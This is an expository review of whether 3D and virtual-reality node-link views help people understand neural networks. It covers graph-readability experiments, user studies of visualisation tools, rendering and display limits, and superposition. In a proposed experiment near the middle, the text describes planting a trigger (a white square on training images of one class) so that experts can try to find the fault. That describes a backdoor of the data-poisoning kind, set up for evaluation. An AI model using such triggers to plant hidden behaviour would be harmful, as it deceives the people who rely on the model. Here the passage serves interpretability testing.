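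The density is also far higher than in any of these experiments. Ware and Mitchell found that the number of links minus the number of nodes predicted errors better than other measures they tried. This makes sense because a connected graph without loops has one link fewer than it has nodes, and every additional link creates another route that a reader can follow by mistake.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Links minus nodes |
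|---|---|---|---|
| Ware and Franck's nine-display experiment | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| Fully connected network with layers of 4, 8 and 3 | 15 | 56 | 41 |
| McGuffin and colleagues | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| Kotlarek's power grid | 4,941 | 6,594 | 1,653 |
| Rogawski's digit classifier | 922 | 101,632 | 100,710 |

By this measure, a network of 15 neurons is already harder to trace than Ware and Franck's graph of 75 nodes. Nobody has shown that the rule holds for layered drawings, whose regular order may make them easier to follow, or for a difference as large as 100,000. Still, it suggests that the results for 1,000-node graphs are weak evidence about a neural network with 1,000 neurons. The headset's only significant advantage in accuracy was on Kotlarek's power grid, which was both the largest and the sparsest of the three networks. It had about four links for every three nodes, nearly the same ratio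 as Ware and Franck's graphs.

Even on flat screens, layered graphs become awkward well before every link is present. *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students read such graphs at link densities of 25% and 50%, where a fully connected layer has a density of 100%. The graphs were drawn as node-link diagrams, matrices and quilts (a matrix-like drawing designed for layers). The researchers needed a monitor of 2,560 by 1,600 pixels to fit the node-link diagrams and matrices. They reminded participants that they could click on nodes, because clicking on links is difficult in a dense diagram.

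Reading signed numbers is a separate problem, and the Konstanz experiment comes closest to testing it. Participants judged whether the blue or the green network had more total weight at a node, which is much like judging whether a neuron's positive inputs outweigh its negative ones. With the node-link diagram, they were right 99% of the time at the lower density (about three links per node on average) and 89% at the higher density (about six). Each neuron in the middle layer of Rogawski's classifier has 784 incoming links. No one could add those up by eye in any display, so a tool would have to print the sum.

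The case for depth is stronger once a program has removed most of the links, because a person exploring a pruned network has to follow routes from one node to another, the task that benefited most in the experiments. The pruning has to be drastic, though, since keeping only the most important 10% of the links in Rogawski's classifier would still leave more than 10,000. Some of Anthropic's attribution graphs are closer to the right size, but they rely on text, which McGuffin and colleagues list as hard to read in 3D.

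Arranging each layer as a grid also saves room, but a user can get that advantage on an ordinary monitor.

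## What have user studies of neural network views measured?

The experiments on abstract graphs used tasks with right answers, so the researchers could count errors. Researchers studying neural network views have mostly collected users' opinions, which show whether people like a tool but not whether they understand a particular model.

### What experts thought

To test their 2020 hypothesis, Bellgardt and colleagues adapted their tool to a research project and then held an expert review. They report in their four-page paper that the experts found the node-link view helpful in this professional context. This finding concerns liking, out of the four outcomes (liking, ease of use, general learning and understanding of a particular model), if liking includes thinking that a tool is worth having.

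An expert review is a reasonable first step because specialists can notice a missing function or a misleading display, and they know whether a tool would fit into their work. But they can't easily judge whether it gives them a more accurate picture of the model, because they don't know the right answer either. Because the tool was adapted to the project, a favourable opinion may owe as much to that fit as to the nodes and links. There is also no way to tell what the headset added without a flat version of the same diagram for comparison.

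Inkarbekov and colleagues' 2023 review says the result supports the idea that node-link diagrams can improve experts' workflow, but it supports a weaker claim, that some experts thought the tool helped them. The review also mentions a 2021 immersive prototype by Nagasaka and Izuhara, who received positive feedback from machine-learning engineers but left usability tests and a comparison with desktop systems for later.

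### What newcomers said they had learned

The German Aerospace Center's tool for newcomers puts the user in a virtual room with a model of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits on the floor. Each layer is a box whose dimensions reflect those of its output. When the user selects a layer, the wall behind the model shows the layer's input, operation and output, with filters and feature maps as grey images. Like DeepVisionVR, the tool shows layers rather than single neurons.

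*Using Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks in Virtual Reality* (Meissler, Wohlan and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a virtual-reality view with 14 people who worked in computer science, most of whom knew little or nothing about convolutional networks. In sessions of about 30 minutes, they read an introductory text, used the headset and then answered a questionnaire. A short account of the same study, *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks with Virtual Reality* (Meissler, Wohlan and Hochgeschwender, 2019), adds that participants spent about 10 minutes in the headset and had no set tasks.

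Participants gave the tool generally good ratings on seven-point scales for qualities such as clarity, intuitiveness and ease of orientation. They described the environment as comfortable, fun and exciting, and half said virtual reality shut out distractions. Seven participants could imagine the visualisation as a 2D or 3D desktop application, which suggests they didn't think the headset was essential.

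The evidence about learning is weaker. Participants rated their own knowledge before the session, after reading the text and after using the headset, and reported an improvement. The rating after the text helps separate the effect of reading from that of the virtual-reality session. But that session also gave people 10 more minutes on the topic and a chance to ask questions, and most people would say they knew more after that in any medium. Another question was whether they could concentrate better than at a computer in a normal office. None of them had used the visualisation on a computer in the study, so they had to compare it with their memory of other work.

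Meissler and colleagues accept that time spent on the topic may explain the learning. They still conclude that the result "definitely shows" that virtual reality doesn't distract people from learning, which they couldn't establish without a group that learned the same material another way. Distraction is a real possibility, because a study they cite by Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer found that adding immersive virtual reality to a science lab simulation increased people's sense of presence but reduced their learning.

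Self-ratings can also go down when people learn something. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students inspected the layers of a language model. Most said they had a better understanding of how such models produce text, but their confidence in explaining the process rose in some cases and fell in others. It fell among those who had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as students correcting an inflated view of their own knowledge, since the same students were making competent observations. If they are right, a rise or fall in self-rated knowledge doesn't reliably show whether someone has learned.

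Meissler and colleagues planned an equivalent desktop version and a larger study to compare the two. In 2022, a team from the same centre, including two of them, presented another virtual-reality tool (Queck, Wohlan and Schreiber (2022), in *Neural Network Visualization in Virtual Reality*). According to Inkarbekov and colleagues, five people used it while thinking aloud, which helps reveal where users get stuck. Their comments suggested that the environment was intuitive and helpful. But some couldn't work out how the input layer related to the feature maps. The pooling layers, which shrink feature maps, also looked too much like the feature maps.

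The first of those difficulties is more informative than the praise. The main thing a newcomer has to learn about a convolutional layer is the step from an image to a feature map, and people can evidently find a scene intuitive without understanding that step.

A group at Purdue University has built a more detailed teaching tool, described in *An XR Environment for AI Education* (Gu, Garcia and colleagues). The learner sits at a table and wears a headset that also shows the real room. A small digit classifier appears on the table or curves around the learner, who can point at any neuron or connection to read its details, or draw a new digit for the network to classify. Gu and colleagues present the tool as work in progress and report no user study. Members of the group have since examined how students explain neural networks after learning about them this way (Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues,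 2025, *Students' Conceptual Explanations of Neural Networks Enabled by Extended Reality Learning*). Students' explanations are better evidence of general learning than ratings of their own knowledge, because a researcher can check the explanations for mistakes.

### Ease of use and mental effort

The NeuroViz study has the most detailed ratings of any recent evaluation of a node-link view. NeuroViz animates training with green pulses that travel forward through the network as it calculates an answer and red pulses that carry the error back. Each weight changes only when the error signal reaches it. In the study, 31 graduate students tried seven tools, including NeuroViz, and then rated each for usability, workload and trust. Workload was the average of four items (mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration) on a scale from 1 to 5. NeuroViz scored 1.68 and TensorFlow Playground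 1.75, while the other five tools ranged from 2.11 to 2.38.

Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that none of the differences in workload between NeuroViz and the other tools was statistically significant. They are too hard on their own tool here. Six comparisons give chance six opportunities to produce a false result, so they use a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction. It can take either of two forms:

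multiply each p-value by 6 and compare it with 0.05

or leave the p-value alone and compare it with 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083

Sharma and Rawassizadeh correct for multiple comparisons twice, by multiplying the p-values and by lowering the significance threshold to 0.0083. In the comparison with Transformer Explainer, the p-value for workload was 0.0072, which is below that threshold. They multiply it to get 0.0434, which is above the threshold, so the difference seems not to be significant. With the correction applied once, NeuroViz had a significantly lower workload than five of the six other tools, all except TensorFlow Playground. It also had significantly better usability than the same five, though they count only four.

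The students found NeuroViz easier than most of its rivals, but part of that may be due to its subject. NeuroViz draws a small, fully connected network, a kind these students had already studied. Transformer Explainer shows a language model, which is harder to follow in five to seven minutes however good the picture is. The students also rated the tools only after using all seven, so they had to remember one they might have tried more than half an hour earlier. The data for Transformer Explainer and another language-model tool came from a separate phase of the study. Usability scores for those two varied much less than for the others, which is a reason to be wary of comparing them directly with the other tools.

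NeuroViz also had the highest average for trust, 4.20 out of 5, although only its lead over Netron, a viewer for network architectures, was significant. Participants rated, for example, whether they could rely on a tool's outputs and felt confident that its results were accurate. High trust is a good result only if the tool deserves it. One student did recognise a limit of the tool, remarking that a newcomer "wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on" without more guidance.

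### Testing what people learned

PatchLens is a browser tool that lets people without a technical background intervene in a large language model. Its grid of tokens and layers is much like InTraVisTo's, with each cell showing the token closest to the model's vector at that point. Arrows like those in a node-link diagram connect the grid's cells and show the order of the calculation.

The user can drag a cell from one prompt's grid onto another's, which copies the vector across and reruns the rest of the calculation. Researchers call this activation patching. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model Llama 3.1 70B normally continues with "Rome". If the user copies in a layer 20 vector from a similar prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer changes to "Paris". The copied vector was therefore enough to change this answer, although the same information may be present elsewhere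 in the model.

To evaluate PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online with no formal background in AI. They randomly assigned 32 to PatchLens with a guided tutorial and 29 to Transformer Explainer, which shows the parts of a much smaller language model as a flow diagram. The session, including the surveys, took a median of 54 minutes. Afterwards, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models work, such as whether a model produces text one token at a time and whether a confident answer is necessarily correct.

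| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 13 (mean) | 7.44 | 8.66 | No |
| Own ability to explain the material, 1–5 (mean) | 3.45 | 3.30 | No |
| Mental demand, 0–10 (median) | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | Yes |

The knowledge result is inconclusive, and Lincroft and colleagues don't claim that the tools taught equally well. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 2.78 questions for Transformer Explainer to one of 0.34 for PatchLens. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

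2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The reliability figures in the paper imply that s was about 3.1, which gives 2.2 questions for groups of 32 and 29. To detect a difference as small as the one they observed, they would have needed about 100 people in each group.

One question was also unfair to PatchLens because all the answer options mentioned the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91.

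In the first two rows of the table, PatchLens users rated their own ability to explain the material slightly higher than the other group did but scored lower on the test. Neither difference is statistically clear, but a study that relied on self-ratings, as the 2019 headset study did, would have ranked PatchLens higher. Within each group, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher (correlations of 0.44 and 0.52), so self-ratings seem more useful for comparing people who used the same tool than for comparing tools.

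The difference in what people typed is striking, and some of the prompts look like small experiments. The tutorial includes a prompt showing that the model has no access to earlier conversations. One participant wrote a new version, asking for their mother's name "again" after claiming to have told the model the day before. Such prompts are at least evidence of interest. But some of the difference came from the setup, because the tutorial invited people to try a prompt of their own in each unit, and PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, whereas Transformer Explainer opens with an example already in place.

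PatchLens users also reported less mental demand, but they gave the tool 59.1 on the System Usability Scale, below the usual benchmark of 68. Transformer Explainer also scored below 68. In written comments, 35% of the PatchLens group mentioned trouble with the controls, compared with 10% of the other group. Jargon and missing background knowledge bothered 10% of the PatchLens group and 45% of the other group. These percentages are rough, because the two researchers who sorted the comments often disagreed at first.

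The study therefore measured liking, ease of use and general learning. It didn't test understanding of a particular model, even though patching is meant to show what one model does with one prompt. To keep the comparison fair, Lincroft and colleagues asked only about things that either tool could teach, which excluded anything that only patching could show. Participants did rate their agreement with the statement that they could explain why a model gave one response and not another. More people's ratings rose with PatchLens, but the difference between the groups was unclear, and this rating is again a measure of confidence. The program could easily test understanding by asking the user to predict the new output before each drag and keeping score.

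Other studies, all using ordinary screens rather than headsets, suggest that interactive pictures can sometimes teach general concepts. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which people who used Transformer Explainer answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who used blog posts or videos. Users of TransforLearn, another interactive tool, did better on most questions than readers of a blog tutorial. Zhao and others compared interactive articles with static versions and with no tutorial. Interaction improved people's understanding of three topics, but scores on another topic, language models, fell in every condition, including the one with no tutorial.

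### How few studies there are

Inkarbekov and colleagues searched five databases for work on visualising AI systems in virtual reality, most recently in January 2023. They started with 940 records and kept only 18. Several of those don't belong to the field: three are surveys, and others are about landscape design, gene networks and the display of scientific data in general.

Judging by the summaries in Inkarbekov and colleagues' review, only about five of the 18 papers describe how people responded to a view of a neural network. They include Meissler's study with 14 participants, Queck's with five, the Aachen expert review, and the feedback from Nagasaka and Izuhara's engineers. The count may be a little low because the review used a filter that favoured influential papers, but Joos and colleagues' later survey listed no such studies in its neural network category.

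The remaining study, by VanHorn and Çobanoğlu (2022), is the most interesting because it measured performance. It compared a conventional drag-and-drop interface with their virtual-reality tool, which lets non-experts build networks that classify biomedical images. According to Inkarbekov and colleagues, participants built more accurate models and fixed faulty ones faster in virtual reality. Participants also enjoyed virtual reality significantly more, which VanHorn and Çobanoğlu suggest partly explains the better performance.

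This is the best evidence so far that an immersive tool can help people work with a neural network, but it doesn't show that seeing a trained network's weights and activations in three dimensions helps anyone understand it. Non-experts can fix a badly assembled network by learning which layers belong where, without knowing why a trained network confuses two kinds of cell. The two interfaces also differed in more than the headset, so differences in their controls or explanations could account for part of the gain.

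### A test that could settle the matter

A better experiment would give experts the same trained network in three forms: an immersive node-link view in a headset, the same 3D diagram on a monitor with mouse rotation, and only a searchable table that can be sorted by weight, activation or contribution. All three would offer the same numbers and the same ways to select a neuron or feature map. The experiment could then separate the effect of immersion (headset versus monitor) from the effect of the diagram (monitor versus table), which the Aachen review couldn't do.

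Gu and colleagues suggest testing their own tool either with separate groups for the headset and the desktop or with a crossover, in which everyone uses both with different material. A crossover makes more sense because experts are hard to recruit. It needs three networks of similar difficulty, since experts will remember a network they have already studied.

| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
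|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headset, network A | Monitor, network B | Table, network C |
| 2 | Monitor, network C | Table, network A | Headset, network B |
| 3 | Table, network B | Headset, network C | Monitor, network A |

Every display appears once with every network and once in every session, so neither an easy network nor practice favours any display. In this table the monitor comes either first or straight after the headset, so three more groups should use the displays in the reverse order. Everyone would also need to practise with the headset until its controls no longer slowed them down, because difficulty with the controls was one of the likely problems in Kotlarek and colleagues' experiment.

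In the main task, the expert would predict the effect of an intervention. The experimenter names an input and a feature map and asks what the network's answer will be with that map switched off. The program runs the network only after the expert has committed to a prediction. The experimenter should choose cases in which a simple rule, such as "switching off the most active map changes the answer", fails about half the time. Otherwise people could score well by knowing only that rule.

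How many experts would this take? Suppose they answer 12 questions with each display and get 60% right with one and 75% with another. Luck alone gives the difference between one person's two scores a variance of (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 12 ≈ 0.036. If experts also differ somewhat in how much a display helps them, adding perhaps 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.21. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a correction for making two comparisons, is then roughly

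n ≈ (3.1 × 0.21 / 0.15)² ≈ 19

So 24 experts, four in each of the six groups, might be enough. The inputs to this estimate are guesses, and measurements from a pilot study should replace them. The analysis should also allow for some questions being harder than others, as the PatchLens analysis did, so that the result doesn't depend on which questions were chosen.

The other task would be to find a planted fault. Before training, the experimenter could add a small white square to most of the training photographs of one class, so that the network learns to rely on the square to identify that class. To confirm that it does, the experimenter could add the square to photographs of other classes and check whether the network assigns them to that class. The experts would then say whether the network has a fault, describe it, and name up to five feature maps responsible. The program would switch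 off those maps and measure whether the square loses its effect while the network still classifies ordinary photographs correctly. Switching off five maps at random would give a baseline.

Some of the networks should be sound, because an expert who suspects every network will find every fault. A standard measure that takes false alarms into account is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who detects 80% of the faults but also reports one in 40% of the sound networks scores 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Someone who detects 60% with false alarms in only 10% scores 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, which is better despite the missed faults. Because each network yields only one such judgement, this task would need many small networks or more participants than the first.

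The fault shouldn't be obvious in a drawing. A filter whose weights are all zero, for example, would show up as a gap in any diagram, so finding it would test only whether people can read the display.

The experimenter should also record how long each answer takes and how confident the expert is in it, and ask at the end which display the expert preferred. If experts preferred the headset and were more confident with it but predicted no better, they would have enjoyed the immersive view without understanding the model better. If they predicted equally well from the table, the diagram would need another justification, perhaps its use in teaching or presenting results. Either finding would apply only to networks of the size and type tested, which would have to be small enough to draw in full.

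## How large a network can be drawn and read?

Networks small enough to draw in full are tiny by current standards. A computer has to draw every node and link fast enough for a headset, the display has to keep neighbouring lines apart, and a person has to make sense of the result. The person's ability to read the drawing is by far the tightest limit, and better hardware does little to raise it.

### Counting the links

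In a fully connected network, the number of links between two layers is the product of their sizes, so the number of links grows much faster than the number of neurons. The largest example that Oberhauser shows in VR-ANN has layers of 4, 100, 200, 25, 100, 200, 100, 50, 200 and 3 neurons, or 982 in all. Multiplying each layer's size by the next and adding the results gives 83,500 links. A smaller example in the same paper has 432 neurons and, by the same method, 17,975 links. The larger network has 2.3 times as many neurons but 4.6 times as many links.

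The three-by-three filter in the earlier example turned a 28-by-28 grey image into 676 neurons with nine links each. A convolutional layer with 32 such filters has 21,632 neurons and 194,688 links, but only 288 distinct weights. If a second layer applies 64 such filters to those 32 feature maps, each of its 36,864 neurons has 288 incoming links, and the total rises to more than ten million links.

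The table compares these counts with a display of four million pixels per eye, slightly fewer than the about 4.6 million in Meta's Quest 3, a consumer headset. All the figures are calculated from the layer sizes. The last row uses a plausible size for a single layer in a language model.

| What the program draws | Links | Distinct weights | Links per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VR-ANN's largest example | 83,500 | 83,500 | 0.02 |
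| First convolution, 32 filters | 194,688 | 288 | 0.05 |
| Second convolution, 64 filters | 10,616,832 | 18,432 | 2.7 |
| One dense layer, 4,096 to 16,384 neurons | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 | 17 |

A whole language model is far too large to draw and read as a node-link diagram. Llama 3.1 70B, which people explored with PatchLens, has about 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Drawing one line per weight would put about 17,500 lines on every pixel. Some newer open models are even larger.

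### What a computer can draw in time

At 90 frames a second, a headset's computer has about 11 milliseconds to draw the views for both eyes. If it takes longer, the picture lags behind the wearer's head movements, which can make people feel sick. A program that draws a still picture can take minutes.

Graphics hardware builds solid shapes out of triangles. A tube with six flat sides needs 12, so if VR-ANN drew its links as such tubes, its largest example would need about a million triangles for each eye. A good desktop graphics card should manage that if the program sends the links in large batches instead of one by one. The dense layer in the table would need about 800 million triangles for each eye, or 145 billion a second for both. Oberhauser reports no frame rate for VR-ANN, so it is unclear how close the prototype comes to its limit.

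Programmers can get around the rendering limit by drawing thin lines instead of tubes, or by leaving out whatever is behind the user. They can also draw a feature map as one flat image, as Linse and colleagues do in DeepVisionVR. The image needs only two triangles, however many neurons the map contains. These methods help a scene run smoothly, but it can still be illegible.

### What the display can resolve

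Each line covers many pixels, so lines start to merge long before there are as many lines as pixels. If the lines in a view average 300 pixels long and one pixel wide, about 13,000 of them laid side by side would cover a four-million-pixel display. VR-ANN's 83,500 links would cover it six times over if the whole network filled the view. Real lines overlap unevenly, so some of the background would still show, but the crowded areas would be a solid mass.

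Moving closer can separate two lines that had merged, because the same number of pixels then covers a smaller part of the network. But the user can no longer see where most of the other lines begin and end. The user also has to approach feature maps a few at a time, because if 20,000 of them shared the display equally, each would get a square of about 14 by 14 pixels.

This limit rises only in proportion to the number of pixels in the display. With three times as many pixels, the dense layer would still have more than five links per pixel.

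### What a person can read

In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for the size at which people can no longer follow links in an ordinary flat diagram. They showed 42 graphs to each of 22 people with a background in computer science. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25, and two, four or six links per node, with two graphs for each combination. In each graph, two nodes were orange, and participants had to say how many nodes lay on the shortest path between them, or answer "unsure". They had no time limit but couldn't use the mouse to highlight anything.

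The next table gives the smallest size at which more than half of the answers were wrong or unsure. The last column is arithmetic.

| Links per node | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

When networks had at least 75 nodes and six links per node, people answered correctly about one time in six, no better than guessing among the six possible answers.

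Yoghourdjian and colleagues also measured mental effort through pupil size, heart rate and the brain's electrical activity. They combined accuracy, response time and people's own ratings into a single difficulty score for each graph. Pupil size and most of the brain measures rose with difficulty at first and then fell. The researchers think people stopped trying once a graph became too hard. The fall appeared even with "unsure" answers excluded, so some people may have given up but answered anyway. Response times fit this explanation, since people took no longer over large graphs than small ones when there were six links per node.

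If that is right, an expert using any tool that draws a dense network may give up on tracing a route and still come away with an answer, and neither the expert nor someone timing the task would necessarily notice. The physiological evidence is fairly weak, and the errors are much stronger evidence. The brain recordings were noisy, and pupils also respond to brightness, which changes as more dark lines fill the screen.

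The number of links and the number of nodes each accounted alone for about 70% of the variation in difficulty. The length and straightness of the correct path were poor predictors on their own. An earlier study had found that those two mattered most, but its graphs had only 42 nodes and people answered 93% of the questions correctly. People seem to find the path quickly in a sparse graph, so its shape matters, but in a crowded one they have to examine many wrong paths, so the clutter around the right one matters more.

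These limits apply to one task, one type of graph and one layout, without interaction or depth. Stereo vision and motion raised the readable size about threefold in Ware and Franck's experiments and about tenfold in Ware and Mitchell's. Even a tenfold gain on 300 links would give only 3,000, while VR-ANN's largest example has 83,500, with 85 links per node instead of six. A regular layout in layers might help somewhat, but the improvement would have to be very large to close that gap.

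### Drawing feature maps or groups

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer nodes, each representing a larger part of the network. In the two convolutional layers above, drawing one node for each feature map reduces more than ten million links to 2,080: 32 from the image to the first layer and 32 × 64 from the first to the second. The picture then no longer shows individual weights or which part of the image a signal came from. This approach also helps less in bigger networks, where joining 512 feature maps to 2,048 others still takes more than a million links.

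Grouping similar neurons works the same way in fully connected layers. Layers of 200 and 100 neurons have 20,000 links between them, but putting the neurons in groups of ten reduces this to 200 links, each standing for 100 weights. As with filters, positive and negative weights may cancel when the program averages them. A group also hides any neuron that behaves differently from the rest, and that may be the neuron a viewer needs to find to explain an odd mistake by the network.

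### Leaving out weak links

Thresholding can make a picture as sparse as the designer likes, but the hidden links may decide the result.

Suppose a ReLU neuron has 200 incoming links and no bias. For the current input, one link contributes 0.9 and the other 199 contribute −0.006 each.

strong link: 0.9

weak links: 199 × (−0.006) = −1.194

total: 0.9 − 1.194 = −0.294, so the neuron outputs 0

With a threshold of 0.05, the program draws only the strong link. That link then appears to activate the neuron, which is switched off. Keeping the top 10% of links doesn't solve the problem, because the strong link and 19 of the weak ones still add up to 0.786.

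The weak links have a large total because they all have the same sign. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, they would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be around 0.006 × √199 ≈ 0.08. The strong link would then be a good summary. A viewer can't tell from the remaining links which case applies, so the program should print the total of the hidden links. One extra line labelled "199 other links: −1.194" would correct the picture and take up almost no space. The completeness score for pruned attribution graphs serves a similar purpose.

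### Showing links on demand

A program can also keep all the links but draw only those of a selected neuron. In VR-ANN's largest example, no neuron has more than 300 links, so selecting one hides at least 99.6% of the lines. People failed at about 300 links in the experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, but a selected neuron's links all fan out from a single point, so the user only has to compare them and doesn't have to search for a path.

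The user still has to piece together the whole calculation from separate selections, and the method becomes less useful as layers grow. Selecting one of the 16,384 neurons in the dense layer displays 4,096 incoming lines, so the program would need a threshold or a sorted list as well.

### Replacing links with a matrix

In a matrix, each link has its own cell, so links never cross or hide each other, and colour can show the sign and size of each weight. Matrices suit fully connected layers, which fill every cell. Drawing a matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers in VR-ANN's largest example would take 83,500 cells in total. On a four-million-pixel display, each cell could be nearly seven pixels square, which is small but distinct. The dense layer would still need 17 such displays at one pixel per cell.

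Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola tested people on seven tasks in *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (2004). They found that matrices were better than node-link diagrams for most tasks once a graph had more than 20 nodes, and that node-link diagrams were better only for finding paths. Their graphs were unusually dense, with up to 3,600 links among 100 nodes.

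Sparse graphs can give the opposite result. In *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017), Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov gave 557 people online either a node-link diagram or a matrix of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links between ingredients that recipes often combine. Both versions let people zoom and highlight. People were more accurate with the node-link diagram on five of the ten tasks about connections, and with the matrix on two. Okoe and colleagues suggest that following a link in a matrix is slow because the eye has to travel along a row and a column to find both ends. The matrix also takes up the same space however few links there are.

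A fully connected network is much closer to the dense graphs tested in 2004 than to the ingredient graph, which favours a matrix for inspecting weights, though not for following a signal through many layers. The Konstanz headset experiment favoured the node-link diagram for comparing weights, but its networks had only 40 nodes.

Some designs combine the two approaches. *NodeTrix* (2007) draws each tightly connected group of people in a social network as a small matrix and joins the groups with lines. This design doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary neural network, where the dense connections run between layers and neurons in the same layer aren't linked.

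Quilts are a better fit for layered networks. They chain together one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, so the columns of one become the rows of the next. A quilt takes up about a quarter of the area of a full matrix. In *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs*, Bae and Watson report that people took 46.6 seconds on average to find a path in a quilt, 58.3 in a node-link diagram and 71.2 in a matrix. With 200 nodes, the times were 55.4, 71.1 and 84.2 seconds.

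A quilt's weakness is links that skip a layer, because their destination has no cell of its own. The quilt marks them with a colour or number that the reader has to match to a node elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, 18 students found 93% of paths when the marks used colour alone and 98% when they combined colour with numbers. This weakness would matter for image classifiers with skip connections.

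In Bae and Watson's earlier experiment, people were also faster when the graphs had more links, taking 45 seconds instead of 61. This doesn't contradict Yoghourdjian and colleagues, because Bae and Watson accepted any sufficiently short path, and extra links create more of those. Finding just any path is of little use in a neural network, so the harder task that Yoghourdjian and colleagues set is the better guide.

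### Do selection and movement solve the problem?

In response to the criticism of overload, Oberhauser argues that a tool should first show the network in its full complexity, then let the user reduce it by moving through the scene, selecting elements and hiding connections. On this view, the 83,500 lines are only a starting point, though Oberhauser hasn't yet tested this approach with users.

Experiments with other kinds of graphs give good evidence that selecting nodes helps people read a network. *Supporting visual queries on medium sized node-link diagrams* describes an experiment with networks of 32 to 3,200 nodes on an ordinary screen. When the user selected a node, the program highlighted the nodes a few links away, and people could answer questions about nearby nodes quickly even in the largest network. Without highlighting, they made many errors even with 32 nodes. Federico and Miksch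 also found that highlighting a node's neighbours in graphs that change over time generally made people more accurate, though sometimes slower. The limits that Yoghourdjian and colleagues found are therefore too strict for an interactive tool.

The evidence that movement helps people read large networks is limited. Ware and Bobrow (2004), in *Motion to Support Rapid Interactive Queries on Node-link Diagrams*, found that highlighting nodes with motion worked better than a static highlight, but the later experiment with up to 3,200 nodes found the two equally effective. In both cases the nodes moved while the user stayed still. The evidence for the user's own movement comes from path tracing in much sparser graphs, where turning the graph with a mouse helped about as much as head tracking.

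Selection also relies on a node having few neighbours. In a sparse network, the nodes within two links of a selected one are usually a small part of it. In VR-ANN's largest example, going two links in both directions from a neuron in the layer of 25 reaches 625 of the 982 neurons. Highlighting is therefore useful for direct links, but extending it further soon includes most of the network. To follow a signal further, the program has to rank the routes and discard most of them, which has the same problem as thresholds.

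## When does a drawn connection explain what the model does?

A full drawing of a small network accurately records its calculation, but it may not explain the model's answer, even to a user who follows every link without a mistake. A neuron may not stand for anything a person can name, and a link that carries a strong signal may make no difference to the output. People also sometimes feel they understand a neuron whose behaviour they can't predict.

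### Several features in one neuron

A diagram of neurons is easiest to read when each neuron responds to one thing, such as a dog's snout. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Brain cells can be similar. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

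One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets its own direction, meaning its own pattern of activations across several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in small networks that they trained on artificial data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) writes their model as

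h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, h holds the activations of a smaller number of neurons, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x from h. The neurons in h have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative.

Suppose three features share two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
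| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron has a value of −0.5 whether feature B or feature C is present. If a link with a weight of −2 leads from it to a later neuron, that link contributes 1.0 in both cases, so even an accurate drawing of the link can't show which feature was present. To tell them apart, a viewer also has to look at the second neuron. In a real layer, a feature may be spread over far more neurons than anyone can compare by eye.

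The network can still separate the features by computing a score for each one. It multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the results. When only B is present, the scores for A, B and C are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, 1 and 0. When B and C are both present, the activations are −1 and 0, and B and C each score only 0.5. When all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and the network recovers nothing. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more occur together in about 0.7%.

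Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions and found that the arrangement depended on how often the features occurred. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

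Whether features line up with neurons also depends on the layer's design. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which encourages alignment but doesn't guarantee it. Nothing similar acts on the separate entries of the vectors that pass between a transformer's layers, so a diagram with one node per entry would have nodes with no particular meaning. The two neurons in the example have the same problem, because rotating all three directions together would change the mixture of features in each neuron without changing x′.

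### Neurons with a meaning of their own

Some neurons match a single feature. Elhage and colleagues cite neurons that detect curves in the early layers of the image classifier Inception-V1. They thought such neurons were rare in language models, but newer results suggest that language model neurons match single features better than they thought.

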